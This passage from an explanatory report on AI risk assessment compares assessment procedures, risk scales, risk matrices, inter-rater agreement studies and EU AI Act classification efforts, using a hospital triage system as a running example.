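The National Research Council committee considered moving all assessments to a separate organisation but rejected the idea. It found no clear evidence that one structure worked better than another, and it expected a separate body to respond less well to regulators' needs. The committee thought the basic problem was a lack of scientific knowledge, which reorganising the agencies wouldn't fix. It also warned that even much better assessments would not end the controversy.

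In 1996 another committee went further. In the National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, it argued that scientists and the public should work together from the start, because scientists can answer a question very well and still have answered the wrong one. It gave several examples:

- **Dioxin:** In 1994 the Environmental Protection Agency completed a $6 million review of an estimated $1 billion worth of research. Scientists still disagreed about the link to cancer. Even a perfect answer would have told people near a planned incinerator nothing about the other chemicals, or about whether their area already had more than its share of polluted sites.
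- **Yucca Mountain:** The US spent billions of dollars studying whether radioactive waste might leak from a proposed underground store in Nevada. The studies reassured many technical experts but not most Nevadans. One objection was that Nevada had no nuclear power plants and had already hosted the country's nuclear tests.
- **East Liverpool, Ohio:** Engineers ran test burns at a waste incinerator to reduce uncertainty, but the burns made the dispute worse. Some neighbours feared that so much money would be spent before the results came in that the government could no longer say no.

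At the hospital, assessors who followed the 1983 model would measure the triage system's error rates under published guidelines, and managers would then weigh the results against patients' concerns. Under the 1996 model, patients would help choose what to measure. Patients answering in a second language might ask why the system can't take answers in their own language, a question that a study of error rates would not address.

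The main argument for the older model is that it protects the science. If interested parties help shape every step, a well-organised group could steer the assessors away from an inconvenient question. The newer model also takes more time and money. The 1996 committee accepted that most decisions don't need much of either, and noted that air and car safety had improved for decades while few citizens understood the technology. A sensible compromise is to let the public help choose the questions and guidelines, and leave the measurements to specialists.

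### Two research communities

Assessors who want to combine technical and ethical evidence often have to draw on two groups of researchers. AI safety researchers mostly study how to control capable systems and prevent catastrophes, while AI ethics researchers mostly study discrimination, lack of accountability and other present harms.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords to label each as safety, ethics or mixed, and mapped co-authorship among researchers with at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. If specialists had chosen co-authors regardless of field, the figure would have been about half.

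This is good evidence that specialists in the two fields work separately, but it is weak evidence about everyone else. The overall 83.1% matches the study's separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) only if the calculation leaves out collaborations with mixed authors, who made up 51% of the authors on the map. Some of them may really connect the two fields, while others may have just used a few keywords from the other field.

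Roytburg and Miller also warn that the fields depend on a few connecting authors. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of this concentration comes from a few prolific authors rather than from the divide between the fields.

The two fields also use different evidence. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. These are the shares of papers in each field that used a given kind of evidence:

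| Evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| The inner workings of models | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

In the same study, 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Part of this difference comes from the study's definitions, which place most research on discrimination under ethics. The study also leaves out company reports, where a lot of safety work appears. These limitations don't as easily account for the differences in evidence between the two fields, which help explain why a safety researcher and an ethicist might not accept each other's findings.

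Some risks concern both safety and ethics. Several papers in the study found that filters for toxic language treat speakers of African American English unfairly. A safety team might measure how many abusive messages a filter blocks, while an ethics team might measure whose harmless messages it blocks. A hospital that buys the filter needs both measurements.

Each field has a serious complaint about the other. Ethics researchers argue that a focus on speculative catastrophes takes money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Some safety researchers reply that extinction would make every other problem irrelevant. Engineers also complain that calls for "justice" can be too vague to tell them what to change in a model. Roytburg and Miller don't take sides, and they make three proposals to bring the fields together:

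- **Shared tests:** a model would have to resist attempts to get round its safeguards and also treat groups fairly.
- **Joint conference tracks:** technical and social scientists would have to write papers together, and reviewers from both fields would judge them.
- **Shared methods:** ethics auditors could use safety researchers' tools for looking inside models, and safety researchers could use ethicists' methods for involving the public when they decide which human values a model should follow.

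The shared test is the most relevant to a common assessment because a model has to pass both parts, and nobody has to convert unfairness into security. But someone must still choose the two pass marks, and the test can't rank a fairer model against a more secure one. Companies could also cover both kinds of harm in one document. Silva and Oduro note that NVIDIA and Cohere already include discrimination in their frontier safety frameworks.

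### What more data could settle

Jackson and colleagues distinguish problems that come from missing data from those that come from conceptual disagreement or from institutions. The same distinction helps with the disputes at the hospital and beyond:

| Dispute | Would more data help? | Who could settle the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| How many errors do nurses catch? | Yes, within weeks | Nobody needs to |
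| Do two safeguards fail together? | Yes, if the supplier allows tests | A regulator could require the tests |
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? | Slowly, and perhaps too late | Governments must choose how cautious to be |
| What should assessors assume when data run out? | Only partly | A public body could write guidelines |
| How much worse is a missed case of discrimination than a false alarm? | Data can show the consequences but not how much they matter | Lawmakers and courts, or the hospital within the law |

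The dispute over whether rights can be weighed at all belongs in the last row, and so do many of the disagreements about responsibility in the survey of 272 experts.

People can sometimes make a political decision without agreeing on the facts. One sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues argued that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. A government that agreed and set its limit at 0.1% could act without waiting for the two camps to settle their argument.

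## How the procedures compare and whether assessors reach the same result

The seven approaches mostly agree on the steps of an assessment, but none sets a common limit on acceptable risk. In this table, "yes" means that two assessors following the approach would share the feature, even if few people use it yet.

| Approach | Harms covered | Who assesses | Form of the result | Common process | Common scale | Common threshold |
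|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and NIST frameworks | Potentially any, depending on the organisation | The organisation | Ratings on its own scale | Yes | No | No |
| European draft, prEN 18228 | Health, safety and fundamental rights | The supplier | A file of risks, each judged acceptable or not | Yes | No | No |
| HUDERIA | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Whoever builds, buys or runs the system | Graded harms and a plan to reduce them | Partly | No | No |
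| Probabilistic risk assessment for AI | Harm to people, society and the biosphere, with no row for rights | A team of assessors | A risk level from 0 to 9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Numerical cyber models | Economic damage from cyberattacks | Researchers, with human or simulated experts | Dollars per year, with a range | Yes | Yes | No |
| Survey of 272 experts | Ten kinds of harm from 24 groups of risks | The experts | The chance of each of five levels of harm | Yes | Partly | No |
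| Company risk reports | Mostly catastrophic harms | The company, sometimes with outside reviewers | A written argument and a rating such as "low" | Partly | Partly | No |

The requirements in Article 9 of the EU AI Act mirror the steps in ISO 31000 and Guide 51, according to *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026). In that paper, four raters sorted 87 requirements from the Act and put all 18 from Article 9 in one category, for rules that establish how an organisation manages risk.

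The clearest common scales come from small research teams, which only had to agree among themselves. ISO and the Council of Europe needed the consent of many parties and left the scale to users. So the two "yes" entries for scale show that someone can write a common scale, which is much easier than getting an engineer and a human rights lawyer to accept it. Acceptance is harder still when the scale has to cover more kinds of harm. The cyber models have the simplest unit and the narrowest range of harms. The survey covers the most kinds of harm, but its experts never agreed that the harms at each level were equally bad.

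### What the scales imply about a life

A scale that puts deaths and money on the same level implies an exchange rate between them:

| Source | People | Money | Money beside each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of 272 experts, "catastrophic" | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Probabilistic risk assessment for AI, most levels | 1 death | $10 million | $10 million |
| California's SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
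| OpenAI's 2025 framework, "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million |

California's implied figure per death is 200 times the survey's, but neither was meant to put a monetary value on a life. When Saeri and colleagues raised their financial threshold for a catastrophe tenfold, the implied figure rose from $10,000 to $100,000 per death, even though no one's view of the value of a life had changed. SB 53 has separate triggers for deaths and financial damage, and either is enough, so applying the law never requires weighing deaths against money.

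The gap still matters when comparing results. Suppose one AI-driven cyberattack kills 60 people and does no other damage, while another destroys $900 million of property and hurts nobody. In the survey, the first is "substantial" and the second is "severe", one level worse. Under SB 53, only the first is large enough to count as a catastrophe. A government that ranked the attacks by severity would get opposite results from the two sources, even with perfect information about both attacks.

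The US Department of Transportation has valued each prevented death at about $13 million when weighing the costs and benefits of safety rules, which is much closer to California's figure than to the survey's. A new scale could start from a number like that. But there is no similar figure for a rigged election, or for the longer wait that the hospital's triage system causes for second-language patients.

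### How a risk matrix can misrank

Many assessors avoid such figures by using a risk matrix, a grid that plots likelihood against severity. Cox observed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that national and international standards had encouraged organisations to adopt risk matrices, although little research had tested whether they improve decisions.

Cox's analysis shows that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose both axes run from 0 to 1, with cuts at 0.33 and 0.67, and assessors rank the cells by multiplying the row number by the column number:

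| | Likelihood | Severity | Expected harm | Cell | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.096 | Row 1, column 1 | 1 |
| Risk B | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.017 | Row 2, column 1 | 2 |

Risk B scores twice as high as risk A, although its expected harm is less than a fifth as large. Risk B is just above the cutoff for likelihood, while risk A is just below both cutoffs. On a grid with only three ratings, both might be rated "low", so the difference in expected harm would be hidden but not reversed.

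The 2009 Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains when a risk matrix's ranking agrees with a numerical one. For example, if a designer wants every "high" risk to have more expected harm than every "low" one, no cell in the bottom row of likelihood can be "high", because that row includes events that almost never happen, and their expected harm is close to zero.

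This is awkward for AI because many of the feared catastrophes belong in the bottom row. A designer might still reasonably rate them "high", since an irreversible disaster deserves attention even when it is improbable. But users should know that the matrix then no longer ranks risks by expected harm.

Critics disagree about what should replace risk matrices. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for fully quantitative assessment, with ranges and probability distributions. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, prefer to rank harms by severity without assigning numbers, because numerical scores for AI harms are often arbitrary. They cite earlier research which found that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, often gave the same incident different severity ratings.

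Numbers suit the risk of a system outage because the hospital can count the days and the cost. Ranking by severity avoids false precision for harms with no natural unit, but it doesn't show whether ten minor harms are worse than one serious harm. A hospital that has to divide one budget between these harms would still need to decide that.

### Whether assessors give the same answers

A flawed scale could at least be consistent if different people used it in the same way. A simple test is to give several assessors the same material and count how often they agree, but some agreement happens by chance. If two people each label 90% of systems "low" at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

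kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people actually agree on 90% of systems, kappa is only 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Researchers also use related measures, so the last column of this table allows only rough comparisons:

| What people rated | Assessors | Exact agreement | Reliability |
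|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of 25 threats to an AI payment system | 8 | 92.3% | 0.80 |
| 390 judgments about what AI evaluation reports cover | Pairs from a group of 16 | 85.4% | 0.75 and 0.83 in two samples |
| Strength of 30 security controls | 2 | 60% | 0.58 |
| Safety of AI in mental health | 3 | Not given | Below 0.40 on every factor |

The result for the payment system is the most encouraging. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), the researchers fixed the system's design in advance, and eight people from universities and industry each rated 15 threats after practising on two examples. The raters answered 21 narrow questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated its severity band from the answers. These bands matched an earlier rater's in 111 of 120 cases.

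However, the raters judged only 25 threats, so the reliability figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.98. Judging the severity of known threats, as the raters did, is also easier than discovering threats or estimating how often criminals will use them.

Agreement was lower for the security controls. Two assessors in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) scored each control from 0 to 3, and 96.7% of their scores were within one point of each other. They disagreed mostly where a document described a safeguard but the files contained no evidence of it that an assessor could inspect. For example, a developer might write that it scans its code for flaws but have no automatic check that enforces this. The reliability figure depends on how heavily the calculation penalises large disagreements, and is 0.58 with one common weighting and 0.73 with another.

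*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that three mental health experts disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes. On boundaries and ethical disclaimers, less than 9% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the items, and the rest came from the raters and other noise. When one expert gave a high score, the others systematically gave low ones, because they had different views of what AI should do for a patient. An average of their scores would therefore not represent any expert's view.

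By contrast, the volunteers in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) judged only what companies and researchers had reported, not whether an AI system was safe. Their fairly high agreement suggests that assessors can check a report for missing information much more consistently than they can judge how dangerous a system is.

### Classifying systems under the AI Act

The EU AI Act asks a seemingly simpler question, whether a system belongs in the high-risk category. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) tried to answer it for 106 business systems, under drafts of the law:

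| Class | Systems |
|---|---|
| High-risk | 19 |
| Low-risk | 44 |
| Unclear | 42 |
| Prohibited | 1 |

The high-risk share was therefore 18% if none of the unclear systems were high-risk, and 58% if all of them were. The law left some doubt about the meaning of terms such as "safety component". For instance, a program that predicts when a machine will need repairs might prevent an accident, but it often isn't part of the machine.

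This study has no agreement rate because it gives only one classification per system. It asks European officials to classify the unclear cases and find out whether "different people agree with each other".

A later study, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), used the final law. Five language models voted on the risk class of products from 628 German startups, and two people then checked the labels. They couldn't classify 69 of the startups. For the other 559, the final label matched the models' label for 501 (89.6%).

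That figure overstates how often people and models would agree independently, because the reviewers saw the models' answer first. The two reviewers settled their disagreements by discussion, and the study doesn't report how often they agreed with each other. They changed 58 labels, 57 of them to a less strict class. The models may have been too cautious, as the study concludes, but reviewers shown a plausible "low-risk" label may also be slow to question it.

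Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, asked 78 employees of a large industrial company to classify their own AI systems with an online questionnaire. Researchers watched 11 of them and let the other 67 work alone. Twenty-one of those 67 reported trouble with particular questions, and nine mentioned the question about whether another EU law requires an outside assessment of the product. Some of those the researchers watched misread the question about prohibited uses and considered how somebody might misuse their system, not what they had built it for. Each person classified a different system, so the study can't show how often two people would agree.

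In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) give a reason to expect assessments to differ between professions. The computer scientists and the legal scholar on their team each spotted high-risk cases that the other profession missed. If the hospital had asked only one profession, it could have missed a legal duty.

The European Commission has since tried to reduce the uncertainty. It published draft guidelines with examples in May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026). No published study appears to have tested whether people who use the guidelines agree more often.

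### Why assessments fail, and the missing test

Murphy and Matthews (2026) argue in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that AI risk assessments fail mainly because assessors rely on subjective estimates. People tend to be optimistic, stick to the first number they hear, and remember recent incidents too well. Employers can make this worse, since a high risk rating may delay a launch. The paper cites costly failures such as Zillow's home-pricing algorithm, which led to losses of $304 million, but doesn't examine what the company's risk assessors wrote beforehand.

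Murphy and Matthews propose 64 factors that assessors can observe. The hospital would check whether anyone had tested the triage system with second-language patients, how diverse the hospital's patients are and whether similar incidents had happened before, rather than guess how likely the system is to discriminate. As a rule of thumb, each relevant factor adds one point to a rating that starts at 1 and is capped at 5. *Beyond the Mandate* gives some support to using observable factors, since its raters agreed well when they answered narrow questions.

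The scoring formula that they suggest is less convincing:

risk = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

Assessors rate all three inputs from 1 to 5. If a system has the worst ratings for likelihood and impact, a safeguard rating of 5 makes the last factor zero, so the risk is 5 × 5 × 0 = 0. A safeguard rating of 4 gives a risk of 5. An optimistic safeguard rating can therefore reduce the risk score for a potentially fatal error to zero, and optimism is the bias the authors want to counter. They acknowledge that their framework still needs testing in real organisations and report no rate of agreement between assessors.

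Nobody appears to have published a study in which independent teams applied ISO/IEC 42001, prEN 18228, HUDERIA or the probabilistic framework to the same AI system. Irigoyen and colleagues complain more broadly that current approaches often lack "comprehensive empirical validation". The closest substitutes for such a study are the cyber researchers' comparison of human and simulated experts, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, although METR read the company's conclusions before reaching its own.

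A proper test would need a fair number of systems. If two teams assessed 20 systems and agreed on 16, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. If they agreed on 160 of 200, the range would narrow to between 74% and 85%. The teams should include different professions and find the risks themselves, because a ready-made list would hide much of the disagreement.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove much if both teams had left out the second-language patients' longer wait.

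### One form for different methods

A shared reporting format could make results easier to compare without forcing everyone to use the same method. An engineer and a lawyer at the hospital might each fill in one column of this invented form:

| Field | Engineer | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | The system sends a seriously ill patient home | Second-language patients wait longer |
| How often | 2 of 100,000 patients a year | 10,000 of 100,000 patients a year |
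| How bad | Possible death | 20 extra minutes each, and possible discrimination |
| Compared with | Nurses alone: 3 a year | Patients who write in their first language |
| Evidence | The supplier's estimate | The hospital's records |
| Limit, and who set it | Fewer than 1 a year, set by managers | No unjustified difference, set by law |

With this form, the two hospitals that rated the same triage error "medium" and "high" would both have to report two patients a year out of 100,000, so a reader could see that only their labels differed. The "compared with" field would similarly show when companies use different baselines.

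With the form, the hospital could see that both risks, the missed emergencies and the longer wait, exceed their limits, and it could act on both without converting one into the other. Unlike an average of several models, the form also keeps each method's assumptions visible. It wouldn't show which risk is worse or make the estimates correct.

Canada's federal government already uses a common form. Since 2019, federal projects that automate decisions about people have had to complete an online questionnaire, which Irigoyen and colleagues describe as having 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation. The score places a system at one of four levels, with stricter duties at higher levels, and the government publishes the results. The government can require a common scale because it sets rules for its own departments, but no body has that power over hospitals and AI companies worldwide.

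The appliedAI Institute for Europe has built a more general format, the *Risk Classification Database*. This open collection of AI systems classified by risk is intended partly as "a means of alignment between providers and authorities". A supplier could look up a similar product and compare the reasoning. However, the classifications date from 2023 and don't reflect a later exception in the Act's high-risk rules, so a shared record needs updating when the law changes.

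*LITMUS* (2026) produces "risk cards" that link a use of AI to a named risk, a definition and supporting evidence. In one example, for AI that analyses transport data, the stated risk is that training data probably contain toxic content, which "could pose a risk" in AI applications, potentially including transport. Every field is filled in, but a city trying to improve its bus service would learn little from the card about what might go wrong. *LITMUS* also notes that people often disagree when they try to anticipate harms.

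The agreement studies suggest that a better form would ask for a test result or a log that others can inspect, since the two security assessors disagreed mostly when they had only a description. The form should also have space for explanation. Some employees in the study by Schnitzer and colleagues liked being able to justify uncertain answers in their own words, and assessors could use the same space to report a harm that the form's designers hadn't foreseen.
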